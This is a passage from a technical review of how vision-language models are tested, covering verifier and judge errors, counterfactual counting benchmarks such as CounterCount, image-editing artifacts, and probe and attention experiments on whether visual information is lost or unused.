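The questions also became more elaborate during training. Early ones asked directly about an object, while late ones identified it by description, such as a "surface sprinkled with granular elements". Another late question asked for the traffic light just left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. Jain and colleagues see such questions as evidence of deeper probing. They may be, but a person could also struggle to tell which object is meant, and a question with several conditions may conflict with the rule that it should ask one thing. Errors on such questions still need checking with people and on new photographs before they count as semantic failures.

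### When the verifier is wrong

The reward depends on the verifier's decision, so the questioner gets the same reward for a correct answer that the verifier marks wrong as for a real failure. Even a fairly accurate verifier can produce many false failures, because most models answer most questions correctly.

Take an invented case in which a target gives 1,000 answers and 200 are wrong. The verifier misjudges 10% of each kind. It catches 180 of the 200 wrong answers and also marks 80 of the 800 correct answers as wrong. It therefore reports 260 errors, of which 80, or 31%, are false. In general, if a share $p$ of answers is wrong, and the verifier misjudges a share $a$ of correct answers and a share $b$ of wrong ones, then

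$$\text{false share of reported errors}=\frac{a(1-p)}{a(1-p)+(1-b)p}$$

Searching can make this worse. Suppose the questioner learns to ask about tiny, half-hidden objects, and the verifier marks 40% of correct answers about them as wrong. If the target still gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the verifier still catches 180 of those errors, the verifier now reports 180 + 320 = 500 errors. The number of reported errors has almost doubled, although the target makes no more mistakes than before.

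Jain and colleagues reduce this risk by having Gemini, which had no part in training in the main experiment, grade the final questions. A question that exploits an error peculiar to the Qwen verifier shouldn't count as a failure in the table, although one that Gemini also misjudges still would. The researchers also collected five human judgements per example to check Gemini's decisions. Gemini agreed with people on 80% of 2,000 decisions about whether a question was valid and 75% of 1,200 decisions about whether an answer was wrong. This check doesn't measure the accuracy of the Qwen verifier that supplied the reward.

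Jain and colleagues call this strong agreement, but 75% is modest for a yes-or-no decision, since two judges tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. As a rough calculation, if every disagreement was Gemini's mistake and it misjudged 25% of both correct and wrong answers, 29% of the failures reported for reinforcement learning would actually be correct answers, as would 66% of those reported for the untrained questioner. The true shares of wrong answers would be about 45% and 14%, so the advantage of reinforcement learning would be larger than in the table.

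That calculation assumes Gemini is equally reliable on both sets of questions. If the trained questioner writes questions that are harder to grade, some of its advantage comes from grading errors. Such errors would explain the whole gain only if Gemini misjudged about 43% of the correct answers to the trained questioner's questions. This seems unlikely, and Jain and colleagues report that their human study confirmed the gains were real. Individual failures on the list are less certain than the comparison between methods.

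*FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) is a similar system that has people grade the difficult cases. It trained a questioner against Qwen2.5-VL-32B, whose accuracy on the generated questions fell from 86.58% to 65.53% over four rounds. GPT-4o graded each answer five times, and the system accepted the majority decision only if at least four gradings agreed, each with a reported confidence of at least 90%. A person graded the rest. GPT-4o agreed with people on 88.12% of the cases that passed this test and 61.14% of those that didn't.

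Asking for confidence therefore helps a good deal, but GPT-4o and people still disagreed on nearly one in eight of the accepted cases. Careful grading also doesn't help when the question itself is bad. One of the paper's examples rewords a question about an apple's colour as "What color is the apple not?", which has many correct answers.

### Which errors VLM judges miss

A verifier can also accept wrong answers, so the search misses those failures. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (April 2026), Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues measured how often this happens with stronger judges, testing Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. For written answers, they took reasonably accurate responses to 600 prompts about images and planted an error in each of 1,253 copies. People checked that every change was subtle but should lower the answer's score.

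The planted errors included raspberries in place of strawberries, chocolate sprinkles in place of rainbow ones, and a red shopping bag that wasn't in the picture. The table shows how often the judges missed such changes. Each range runs from the best to the worst of the four models.

| Judge's task | Plain instructions | General rules added | Separate criteria added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
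| Score one answer | 32.3–44.1% | 36.6–47.6% | 24.6–33.3% | 24.6–37.6% |
| Choose between the original and the altered answer | 13.1–22.8% | 13.3–20.5% | 11.6–15.7% | 11.9–17.2% |
| Score an answer against a correct reference | 15.1–21.8% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

A "miss" means something slightly different in each row. When scoring a single answer, the judge missed an error if it gave the altered answer the same score as the original. When comparing the two answers, it missed the error if it didn't pick the original. When given a reference, it missed the error if it gave the altered answer full marks.

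When judges scored single answers, they had the most trouble with changes to directly visible content (an object's identity, colour, texture, position or presence) and changes to the meaning of a scene, such as a cultural detail or a person's mood. In a search for semantic failures, a verifier most needs to catch the changes to visible content. Letting the judges reason for longer didn't consistently help. Sometimes a judge mentioned the error in its explanation but left the score unchanged.

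Harmless changes, such as rewording, also altered the scores that judges with plain instructions gave to single answers. This happened in 50% to 57% of cases, compared with 56% to 68% for planted errors. Some of the score changes that Khan and colleagues count as detections may therefore be ordinary instability. If so, the real miss rates are higher. Judges choosing between two answers were even less stable, and usually preferred one when both were equally good.

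These miss rates don't apply directly to a search for bad questions. Many of the altered answers were long, whereas a verifier often has to check only a count or a colour. About a tenth of the changes only removed a detail or made the wording vaguer, such as calling a Tesla a vehicle. But the judges did worst when they had one answer and no reference (the table's first row), and the verifier in a search usually works under those conditions.

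Such misses may occur partly because judges make too little use of the picture. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had older VLMs choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with people's. GPT-4o matched people 66.45% of the time with the image and 65.46% without it. Its accuracy was 59 points lower when people preferred the less informative answer than when they preferred the more informative one. Judges often chose the wrong answer to a question they had answered correctly when asked it directly.

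Accuracy improved by up to 9.8% when the judge first corrected both answers against the image and then compared them with the corrected version. A verifier in a search could similarly answer the question before seeing the target's reply, though Zou and colleagues didn't test this.

Khan and colleagues warn that judges used to provide rewards may fail to penalise serious errors, and *VIABLE* (2026), which tests VLM judges on assistance for visually impaired people, gives a similar warning. A search that uses such a judge as its verifier can therefore give skewed as well as incomplete results. If the verifier is poor at judging spatial relations, the questioner receives less reward for finding real errors about them and may shift to other kinds of questions.

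The problem is worst when the verifier and the target make the same mistake. Suppose both expect a dog to have four legs. If the target answers "four" for the five-legged dog, the verifier marks it correct and the search misses the failure. If the target answers "five", the verifier marks it wrong and rewards the questioner for a failure that didn't happen. The main experiment by Jain and colleagues used Qwen models for all three roles, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

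People can measure both kinds of error by checking a random sample of the reported failures and another of the answers that the verifier accepted. If 30% of 200 sampled reports prove false, the 95% interval for the share of false reports would be roughly 24% to 36%. The second sample matters just as much, because checking only reported failures doesn't show how many the search missed.

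## Familiar objects and scenes with one feature changed

When a search turns up an apparent failure, someone still has to work out the right answer. Researchers can avoid much of that work by altering the image themselves. They take an image of a familiar subject, change only one feature, and ask the same question about both versions. If they add a leg to a dog, they know the correct number of legs has changed from four to five. The altered version is a counterfactual image, one that contradicts what is usual.

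Pairs like this also make the comparison fairer, because the two versions should differ only in the edit. With $n$ pairs, let $n_1$ be the number the model gets right only in the normal version and $n_2$ the number it gets right only in the altered version. The difference in error rate is then

$$D=\frac{n_1-n_2}{n},\qquad \text{standard error}\approx\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{n_1+n_2-\frac{(n_1-n_2)^2}{n}}$$

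In an invented example with 100 pairs, a model is right on only the normal version in 50 pairs and on only the altered version in 5. $D$ is 0.45, with a standard error of about 0.06.

### Expected objects that are missing

Early tests covered whole objects. POPE (2023), for example, uses yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. VLMs generally tend to answer "yes", so a model may falsely report a fork on a dinner table because of that tendency and not because of the table.

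BEAF (2024) compares VLMs' answers before and after an image is edited. According to Vo and colleagues' summary, it removed common objects from their usual scenes and found that VLMs often answered that the object was still there. A model that says "yes" to everything would make the same error, so the comparison also needs questions about objects that were never in the scene. If a model reports a fork that was removed from a dinner table more often than a bicycle that was never there, the dinner scene is probably contributing to the error.

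The models in these early tests are long out of date. The yes-or-no format has a more lasting weakness because it allows only one wrong answer. A counting question allows many, so researchers can learn from the particular wrong answer a model gives.

### Extra legs, stripes and stars

The test by Vo and colleagues has 464 distinct images from seven domains, including images of five-legged dogs. Image generators made the animals and logos, and computer code drew everything else. The questions are neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", and don't hint at the usual answer.

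The five models scored perfectly on 66 images of unmodified subjects from six of the domains. The table shows the results on the test images.

| Domain | Change | Mean of five models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One leg added | 2.12% | 4.76% |
| Car and shoe logos | A stripe, circle or similar element changed | 6.13% | 14.95% |
| Flags | A star or stripe added or removed | 9.25% | 25.83% |
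| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25% | 84.72% |
| Game boards | A row or column added or removed | 2.26% | 18.15% |
| Optical illusions | Half the images altered to reverse the answer | 50.87% | 48.48% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.44% | 18.15% |
| Mean of the domains | | 17.05% | 30.72% |

GPT-5, released after the main experiment, scored higher than the five-model average, but about 60% of the gain came from chess pieces, and it still missed the extra leg on more than 95% of the animal questions. Its reported score for game boards, 18.15%, is probably a copying error, because it is identical to the score for patterned grids and no number of correct answers out of 168 gives that percentage. Grok-4, another later model, averaged 17.71%, no better than the older models.

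The illusions show most clearly that the models were giving remembered answers. The questions are yes-or-no, so guessing scores 50%. The five models averaged 78.02% on the original illusions and 23.74% on the reversed ones. These figures add up to roughly 100%, as one would expect if the models gave the same answer to both versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception and did better on the reversed versions.

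An expectation can also come from the picture itself. In the patterned grids, the number of marks follows a regular pattern in every cell but one. Vo and colleagues invented these grids, so the models can't have memorised them. Even so, 56.02% of the wrong answers matched what the surrounding pattern would predict for the odd cell.

Expectations don't explain all of the low scores. A Go board has 19 lines in each direction, and counting 18 or 20 closely spaced lines is hard even for someone with no expectation. Small details were also difficult. The five models scored 0.44% on car logos, which take up little of the picture, and 17.57% on the larger shoe logos. People working under time limits scored between about 45% and 96% on the benchmark, although they counted animal legs almost perfectly after two seconds.

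### CounterCount

CounterCount, the broader test of altered part counts, avoids some of these difficulties. Alzahrani and colleagues kept most of the counts small, because VLMs count less reliably as numbers grow. They used an image generator to draw a normal picture of each subject and then edit it, such as by giving a giraffe five heads or a car six wheels. They checked every pair by hand and regenerated the faulty ones. The final 554 pairs cover 379 subjects and 228 kinds of parts.

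Each question has four options: the true count, the usual count and two other numbers. The 16 models answered without written reasoning, and their average accuracy fell from 91.6% on normal images to 49.5% on altered ones. People's accuracy fell only from 98.9% to 97.5%. When the models had to complete a sentence instead of picking an option, their accuracy fell from 90.9% to 46.8%, so the options explain little of the drop.

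The newest models tested were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both from the summer of 2026. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal images, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones, slightly below average. Two open models did best on altered images, Gemma-4-31B with 64.6% and Qwen3.8-27B with 62.1%.

The human scores are based on the majority answer of 25 people per image, which is usually more accurate than one person's answer. These people had also passed a trial in which six of the ten images were altered, so they knew to expect alterations. Models that have been told about the alterations are a fairer comparison. They averaged 53.8%, still more than 40 points below the human scores.

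### Why the wrong answers matter

On the altered images, the models gave the true count 49.5% of the time, the usual count 39.1% of the time and some other number 11.4% of the time. The usual count therefore makes up 77% of the errors.

A model that simply couldn't count should pick each of the three wrong options about equally often, or favour numbers close to the true count. Random errors would match the usual count only a third of the time. Near misses don't explain the figure either. If a part that normally occurs twice appears three times, the options are one, two, three and four, and a model that miscounts by one is about as likely to answer four as two.

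The effect of ordinary miscounting can be roughly estimated from these figures. The two other numbers made up 11.4% of answers, an average of 5.7% each. If miscounting produces the usual count equally often, it accounts for about 17 points of the error rate, and the remaining 33 points need another explanation.

Accuracy at different counts suggests that the models often don't count. Larger numbers are harder to count, and accuracy on altered images fell from 69% when the true count was two to 20% when it was seven or more. On normal images, where a model can recall that a spider has eight legs instead of counting them, accuracy varied between 76% and 100% with no downward trend.

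A model that fails to detect the fifth leg will also answer "four", even if it counts the other legs correctly. The pattern of errors is evidence against random miscounting, but it can't show whether the model missed the change or detected it and gave the usual number anyway.

### Missing parts, insects and larger models

Removing a part misled the models more often than adding one. They gave the usual count for 64% to 67% of images with parts removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with parts added. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook than an extra one.

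The wording of the question may also contribute. In an ordinary photograph, a cat with three visible legs nearly always has a fourth hidden behind the others, so "four" is a sensible answer to "How many legs does this cat have?" The edited areas in CounterCount are fully visible, which makes this reading less reasonable. But unlike the models, the human participants saw an example in their trial, a three-legged cat with "three" as the right answer, so they learned which reading the researchers wanted.

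Accuracy was 20% for insects and other crawling creatures and 82% for houses. The models gave the usual count for 73% of the altered creatures but only 9% of the altered houses. This fits the explanation that the models answer from expectation, since beetles have a fixed number of legs, whereas cottages vary in how many chimneys they have. But insect legs are also thin and numerous, which would make them harder to count anyway.

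The evidence on model size is mixed. In CounterCount, larger models did better within every open family except Gemma 3. Vo and colleagues found nearly the opposite in older models. As Qwen2.5-VL grew from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, its share of usual answers rose from 52.56% to 67.94% and its accuracy fell slightly. Larger models may recognize image content more accurately but also be more biased toward the usual answer, so the result could depend on which effect is stronger.

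### Changes that weaken the expectation

If expectations cause the errors, weakening those expectations should reduce the errors. Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways to do this, and also tried changing the model's attention. The table shows the effects on altered images, in percentage points.

| Change | Models tested | Accuracy | Answers giving the usual count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the subject's name in the question with a general word | 16 | Almost no change | Almost no change |
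| Blur everything except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warn the model that counts may be unrealistic | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Turn on written reasoning | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Increase attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

The drop from normal to altered images was 42.1 points, so even the most effective change recovers only about a tenth of it.

Asking about "this animal" instead of "this parrot" made almost no difference, so the mistake doesn't depend on the name. Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the expectation must originate on the vision side, but the test doesn't establish this. The model may recognise a parrot in the picture and then recall that parrots have two legs, which it could have learned from text.

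Vo and colleagues found that printing the subject's name above the picture lowered average accuracy from 17.05% to 12.56%.

One way to test whether recognising the subject leads to the wrong answer is to blur everything in the image except the parts being counted. This improved accuracy only slightly, perhaps because a sharp leg or wing can be enough to identify a bird.

Vo and colleagues used a stronger version of this idea, removing the background or, for animals, cropping the picture to the legs. Average accuracy rose by 21.09 points and the share of usual answers fell by 40.58, so many of the changed answers were still wrong. Removing the familiar context seems to weaken the expectation and reveal ordinary counting errors. Cropping also simplifies the task by reducing distractions, so weaker expectations may not explain the whole gain.

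The warning was that some images were digitally altered and that models should count only what was visible. People were already 97.5% accurate without it and were 97.8% accurate with it. The older models in the earlier study also gained little from similar instructions. Telling them not to rely on prior knowledge added 1.87 points, and asking them to check their answers added 2.70.

Written reasoning lets a model count the parts one by one. The gain of 3.8 points in CounterCount comes from a single run of four models, with some randomness in their answers, so its exact size is uncertain. Among the older reasoning models, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer and then declined. Vo and colleagues attribute the decline to overthinking. Another possible explanation is that models write more about the questions they find hardest, in which case accuracy would fall because the questions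 are harder, not because the reasoning is longer.

In the attention test, Qwen3-VL-8B's attention to the counted parts was 35.2% higher when it answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. For Gemma-3-4B, the difference was 19.6%. This correlation doesn't show that more attention causes correct answers, because a large, obvious extra leg may both attract attention and be easy to count.

To test for a causal effect, Alzahrani and colleagues increased the attention directly. Attention scores pass through the softmax function, so adding $\log\alpha$ to a score multiplies its weight by $\alpha$ before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. If the counted parts receive 10% of the attention and $\alpha$ is 3, their share becomes

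$$\frac{3\times0.10}{3\times0.10+0.90}=0.25$$

All 14 open models improved, by 0.90 to 5.78 points. However, the researchers tried 12 settings for each model and reported the best one, using the same images to choose the setting and measure the gain. The best of 12 settings will often look better than no change even if none of them helps, and 0.90 points is only five images. The researchers describe the result as an upper bound. The gains suggest that some of the information needed for a right answer had reached the decoder, but they probably account for few of the errors.

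### Traces left by editing

One objection to these results is that the models may be reacting to the editing. An image editor can leave a strange texture around a new leg or make unnoticed changes to the rest of the picture. The model would then fail because of these flaws rather than the number of legs.

The models do not fail simply because the images are generated. In CounterCount, the same generator made the normal and altered pictures, and the models answered 91.6% of questions about the normal ones correctly. In the LANCE experiment on image classifiers, redrawing photographs without changing their captions barely changed accuracy. The models also did badly on the flags and game boards drawn with code, which contain no traces of an image generator.

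CounterCount's altered images did go through one extra step, though, because the generator edited them after drawing the normal version. A direct way to measure the effect of such a step is to run the editor with instructions to change nothing. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) did this with 500 photographs and one model, Qwen3.5-9B. The model had to judge whether a statement was true of the picture, false or undecidable. The researchers measured how far its probabilities for the possible answers moved:

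$$\text{shift}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k\left|p_k-q_k\right|$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of answer $k$ for the original photograph and $q_k$ is its probability for the edited one. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 is the maximum.

| Order of response | Edit | Average shift | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, then explanation | Nothing removed | 0.0348 | 3.6% |
| Answer, then explanation | One object removed | 0.0960 | 9.4% |
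| Reasoning, then answer | Nothing removed | 0.0787 | 8.0% |
| Reasoning, then answer | One object removed | 0.1381 | 13.8% |

Removing an object had a clearly larger effect than just passing the photograph through the editor. Still, the editor alone produced a shift 36% as large as removal did when the model answered first, and 57% when it reasoned first. A study that compares only original and edited photographs could therefore considerably overstate the effect of the missing object.

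An edit that removes nothing may also leave fewer traces than one that removes something and fills the gap. A stricter control would remove something of similar size that is irrelevant to the question.

Traces of editing are unlikely to explain most of the drop in CounterCount. The editor by itself changed 3.6% to 8.0% of answers in this experiment, whereas accuracy on CounterCount fell by 42.1 points. This comparison is rough because the tasks, editors and models differ. The wrong answers are better evidence, because there is no obvious reason why a strange texture would make a model give the usual count in particular. The texture could have this effect if it made the extra part so hard to recognise that the model ignored it, but people recognised those parts without difficulty.

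Researchers also have to check that the edit changed only what it was meant to change. The same 2026 study rejected any pair in which more than 20% of the pixels had changed, or in which less than half of the change fell on the object named for removal. Only 35.5% of the candidates from one dataset and 41.1% from the other passed all the filters, which also excluded pictures with no suitable object. Some errors still got through. The edit and its description were both correct in 87.9% of the 141 pairs checked.

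Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, measured changes inside and outside the target separately. They outlined the object to be edited, aligned the two images and computed the share of changed pixels inside the outline, $r_{\text{in}}$, and outside it, $r_{\text{out}}$. They accepted an edit if

$$r_{\text{in}}>0.10\quad\text{and}\quad r_{\text{out}}<0.30$$

The system retried each failed edit once, which fixed about 20% of the failures, and the researchers discarded the rest. The limits are fairly loose, since nearly a third of the background may change. They also don't test whether the edit is correct. A dog that gains two legs instead of one could pass, so a person still has to count the legs.

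For each of the benchmark's 300 questions, a model answers and explains its answer, and the system then edits something in the picture that the explanation mentioned. In one example, a model identified a racket by its strings. After the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still mentioned strings. An unchanged answer is acceptable if other evidence in the picture still supports it, but the explanation has to fit the new picture. The main score is the share of edits after which both the answer and the explanation fit, and six models scored between 0.44 and 0.60.

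Ding and colleagues also retested the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with another image editor. It scored 0.61 with one editor and 0.60 with the other. When a different language model chose the edits and graded the responses, the scores were 0.53 and 0.54. The failures therefore don't seem to be specific to one editor, and the choice of grader matters more.

### Whether training helps

One remedy for a model that has learned that dogs always have four legs is to train it on pictures of dogs that don't. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a model on counterfactual images made with their method. Before this training, the model did substantially worse on these images than on the originals. Afterwards, its attention was more concentrated on the edited parts of the images. This is encouraging, but the CounterCount results suggest that increasing attention to the relevant parts corrects only some answers.

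Training on difficult images can also improve a model's results on one test and slightly worsen them on another, as fine-tuning PaliGemma on DASH's images did.

Another approach is to teach the model a procedure instead of showing it exceptions. Moondream-2B, a model with two billion parameters, can mark the position of each object it has to count, and Vo and colleagues took the number of marks as its answer. It scored 74.36% on the animals with an extra leg, compared with 2.12% for the five much larger commercial models. It did much worse on logos (16.91%), game boards (1.79%) and the patterned grids (zero).

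Molmo-72B can also point at objects, but does so only some of the time. It scored 48.90% on the animals overall and 90.11% when it pointed. It may have pointed mainly in the easier pictures, so this comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. A change in wording gives somewhat better evidence. Changing "How many legs does this animal have?" to "Count the legs", with similar changes in the other domains, made Molmo-72B and a smaller version point 63.18% of the time instead of 38.87%. Their average accuracy rose from 29.49% to 45.29%. The same change added only 1.20 percentage points for the five commercial models, which had no pointing procedure.

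To find out whether training on altered images teaches a model to attend more closely to images, researchers would have to test it on kinds of changes that were not in its training data. A model trained on pictures of animals with extra legs might learn only that animals in test pictures often have extra legs. If it has learned to attend more closely, it should also do better on logos with an extra stripe and chairs with a missing leg, and it should still answer "four" when asked how many legs an ordinary dog has.

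## Whether the visual evidence is missing or unused

A wrong answer about a five-legged dog doesn't show whether the encoder lost the information about the extra leg or the language decoder failed to use it. The first problem requires a better encoder, and the second requires a decoder that uses the information it receives.

The two explanations make different predictions about a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. From a vector $z$, a linear probe computes the probability of each possible answer $k$:

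$$p(k\mid z)=\frac{\exp(w_k\cdot z+b_k)}{\sum_j\exp(w_j\cdot z+b_j)}$$

Researchers fit the probe's weights $w_k$ and $b_k$ on images whose answers they know, then test it on other images. If the encoder produces identical vectors for a dog with four legs and the same dog with five, no probe can distinguish them, however complex it is. If the vectors record the fifth leg but the decoder doesn't use it, a probe can output "five" even when the model outputs "four".

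A probe's failure is weaker evidence than its success, because the vectors may hold the detail in a form that a linear formula can't extract, or the probe may have had too few training examples. The meaning of the result also depends on which vectors the probe reads. Vectors at the encoder's output show what information the decoder receives. The vector at the last position, where the decoder writes its answer, shows what information has reached that position.

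### Correct information behind wrong answers

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared VLMs with direct readouts of their own encoders. According to Zhaoning Zhang's summary in *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), the readouts did better than the full models on tasks that depend on vision, and Fu and colleagues blamed how the language model used the visual information.

Liu and colleagues, who found unused information about art style inside a language model, made a similar comparison for each question. An art-style question shows a reference picture and two candidates, and asks which candidate shares the reference's style. They read the "values", the vectors that attention averages, at the image positions inside the decoder. Their readout, which needs no training, averages the values within each picture and picks the candidate with the higher cosine similarity to the reference.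 The last column below is calculated from the others.

| Task | Model right | Readout right, model wrong | Model right, readout wrong | Share of the model's errors that the readout got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art style | 53.8% | 33.3% | 6.0% | 72% |
| Visual similarity | 79.3% | 18.5% | 6.7% | 89% |
| Matching points on two similar objects | 36% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 12% |

Guessing between two candidates would give the right answer on half of the items the model got wrong, so the readout's 72% and 89% are well above chance. On matching points, the readout and the model usually failed on the same items. Unused information therefore seems to explain many errors about style and similarity but few about matching points. The readout also has an advantage because its designers built the task into it, while the model has to infer from the question that it should compare styles.

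Liu and colleagues also found signs of lost information. One of their models, LLaVA-OneVision, uses a fine-tuned version of the SigLIP encoder. On all six of their tests of outlining objects and matching points, the vectors that reached the decoder did worse than those of the original SigLIP. On outlining named objects in ImageNet photographs, they scored 51.1, compared with 59.1 for the original. The best values inside the decoder recovered to 54.6, although picking the best of all layers and attention units overstates the decoder's performance. The researchers measured the vectors after both the fine-tuning and the connecting layer, so either could have caused the loss.

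Text placed before the image, unlike the question, can influence the image vectors. When Liu and colleagues put a sentence before the image that said it showed a highway at night, the value vectors' score for labelling parts of such scenes rose from 63.4 to 68.2. A sentence describing a daytime city street instead lowered the score to 62.1. They measured the vectors and not the model's answers, so the answers may not improve.

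### Blurring what the question asks about

Genpei Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, looked at whether answers depend on the relevant part of the picture at all. For the question "Is there a spoon in the image?", one program locates the spoon, another outlines it, and a third step blurs the outlined region. If $p(w)$ is the model's probability for the next word piece $w$ with the clear picture and $q(w)$ its probability with the blurred one, the sensitivity score is

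$$\mathrm{VSI}=\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

The score is zero when the blur changes nothing. For example, if a question has only two possible answers and the probability of "yes" falls from 0.99 to 0.95, the score is about 0.025. Zhang called a model insensitive to an image and question if the score was below 0.05. Across six models and three tests, 40% to 97% of the questions met that condition.

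To test whether the encoders detected the blur, Zhang took 200 images, half from POPE and half from MMVP, and kept the 83 on which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive. For each of the six models, Zhang trained a linear probe to distinguish blurred from clear versions using the output of that model's encoder. The probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Blurring changed the models' most probable word piece on only 2% to 11% of the same images. Zhang concludes that the encoders detect the change but the language side doesn't pass it on.

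That conclusion should be discounted somewhat, because Qwen3-VL's low rate of changed answers (2.4%) largely results from how Zhang chose the images. The other five models weren't used to choose them, but models tend to be insensitive to the same images (the average rank correlation is 0.40), so the selection probably lowered their rates somewhat too.

The probe's task also differs from the model's. The probe detects blur, and an encoder could represent that an object is blurred without representing whether it is a spoon or a fork.

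An answer that stays the same when part of the image is blurred is not necessarily wrong. POPE normally asks about absent objects as often as present ones, and if a picture has no spoon, the correct answer to "Is there a spoon?" is still "no" after blurring. On POPE, Qwen3-VL got 10.5% of its least sensitive fifth of questions wrong and none of its most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, it got more wrong in the most sensitive fifth (25.0%) than in the least sensitive (15.0%).

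Zhang summarises the results by subtracting the rate of changed answers from the probe's accuracy, which gives a gap above 0.65 for every model. But a probe that guessed at random would score 0.50 and still produce a gap of 0.39 to 0.48, so the probe's margin over guessing, 22 to 29 percentage points, is a better measure of what the probe detected.

### Comparing two images

*Seen but Unsaid* gives the probe and the model the same task, to avoid a mismatch between the questions they are tested on. A marker in one image shows a reference point or shape, and the model must pick which of four lettered candidates in a second image corresponds to it. Zhaoning Zhang used three versions: exact copies of random shapes in new positions, the same point in two views of one scene, and the same part of two different objects, such as the beaks of two birds.

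The encoder processes the images separately, so any comparison between them has to happen in the decoder. One probe read the vector at the answer position, where the model produces its answer. A second readout compared the image vectors at the marked locations, which the model has to find itself. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. "Corrected" accuracy removes the effect of any general preference for particular letters. For copied shapes, it is calculated from the reported gap between the probe and the corrected answers.

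| Task | Model | Model, corrected | Probe at the answer position | Advantage of the readout at known locations over the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied shapes | 41% | about 43% | 64% | 36.0 points |
| Same point, two views | 77.0% | 77.8% | 80.4% | 5.8 points |
| Same part, two objects | 43.8% | 46.0% | 43.3% | 16.3 points |

For copied shapes, the result of the comparison reaches the answer position, where a probe can read it, but the model often gives another answer. For parts of different objects, the probe does no better than the model. The image vectors still contain useful information about the match in this case, so that information is lost between them and the answer position. InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma-3-12B showed the same two patterns.

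The readout at known locations got 100% of the copied shapes right, but this means little because the reference and its copy have identical pixels. The readout is more informative for different objects, whose pixels don't match.

When the shapes had familiar names, Qwen3-VL-8B could usually name the marked shape, and it could always find a shape's letter when given the name. Together these two steps should produce about 82% correct answers, but the model got only 63% right when asked to do both at once.

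### A readable detail may not be a used one

The main objection to all such evidence is that a trained probe can extract information the decoder can't use. The probe learns a specific distinction from labelled examples, so it may rely on a pattern in the vectors that plays no part in the model's calculation.

Zhaoning Zhang's own tests support the objection. The probe for four candidates uses three directions in the vector at the answer position. If $P$ extracts the part of a vector $h$ that lies along those directions, one can change only that part:

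$$h'=h+(\gamma-1)Ph$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the signal the probe detects, and setting it to 2 or 4 amplifies it. None of these edits changed accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B or InternVL3.5-8B, on either copied shapes or two views of a scene. Edits along random directions had equally small effects.

The result for two views of a scene casts more doubt on probes. The model usually answered those questions correctly, and the probe matched the right answer 80% of the time, but removing the information the probe read made no difference. The model must therefore have used something else to reach its answers.

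To check whether any edit at that point could change an answer, Zhang pushed the same vector in a direction that directly favours a letter the model had not chosen. This switched 2.8% to 3.8% of the answers on copied shapes and 9.6% to 18.6% on two views, while random pushes switched at most 0.4% and 1.8%, respectively. The layer therefore has some influence on answers, though not much for copied shapes. The edits also touched only three directions in one layer, and the model may hold copies of the same information elsewhere.

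### Experiments that change the model

A stronger test is to change how the decoder handles visual information and observe the effect on its answers. Each decoder layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. Zhang identified 32 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B that link each candidate in the second image to its counterpart in the first.

Simply blocking these links would also reduce the total attention that the candidates pay to the first image, which could cause errors of its own. Zhang therefore kept the total and spread it evenly. If the weights on the $n$ vectors of the first image add up to $m$, each becomes

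$$a_j'=\frac{m}{n}$$

so the head still draws on the first image but no longer on any particular place in it. Accuracy on copied shapes fell by 17.2 points in Qwen3-VL-8B and 20.2 in InternVL3.5-8B. On two views of a scene it fell by 32.2 and 16.8 points. Doing the same to other sets of heads never cost more than 6.8. These heads do contribute to the answers, which no probe could have shown.

On questions about parts of different objects, the same change lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by only 2.2 points and didn't lower InternVL3.5-8B's. We would expect this if the models weren't using these heads for such questions. Zhang then trained only the parts of these heads that determine where they attend, about 0.02% of the model's parameters, on 2,000 examples.

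| What was trained | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| The selected heads | 71.2% | 60.5% |
| Random heads in the same layers | 67.7% | 58.4% |
| All layers, with slightly more trained parameters | 79.2% | 72.8% |

The encoder stayed fixed while the decoder was trained, so its output must have contained enough information for the additional correct answers. This is better evidence than a probe's success because the decoder itself gives the answers. But it doesn't show that the decoder could use the information before this training.

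The case for these particular heads is much weaker. Random heads in the same layers produced most of the gain, and the selected heads added only 3.5 and 2.1 points more. Training them for the new task also lowered InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy on copied random shapes from 52.6% to 36.6%.

Liu and colleagues improved LLaVA-OneVision's results without further training. In the model's last ten layers, some image positions have keys that hardly vary from one picture to another. Preventing the text from attending to them raised the POPE score from 78.1 to 81.2, so these positions had been interfering with the answer. The gain is modest, like those from increasing attention to the counted parts in CounterCount. It suggests that poor use of the image causes some errors, but most errors remain.

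### A mismatch between vision and language

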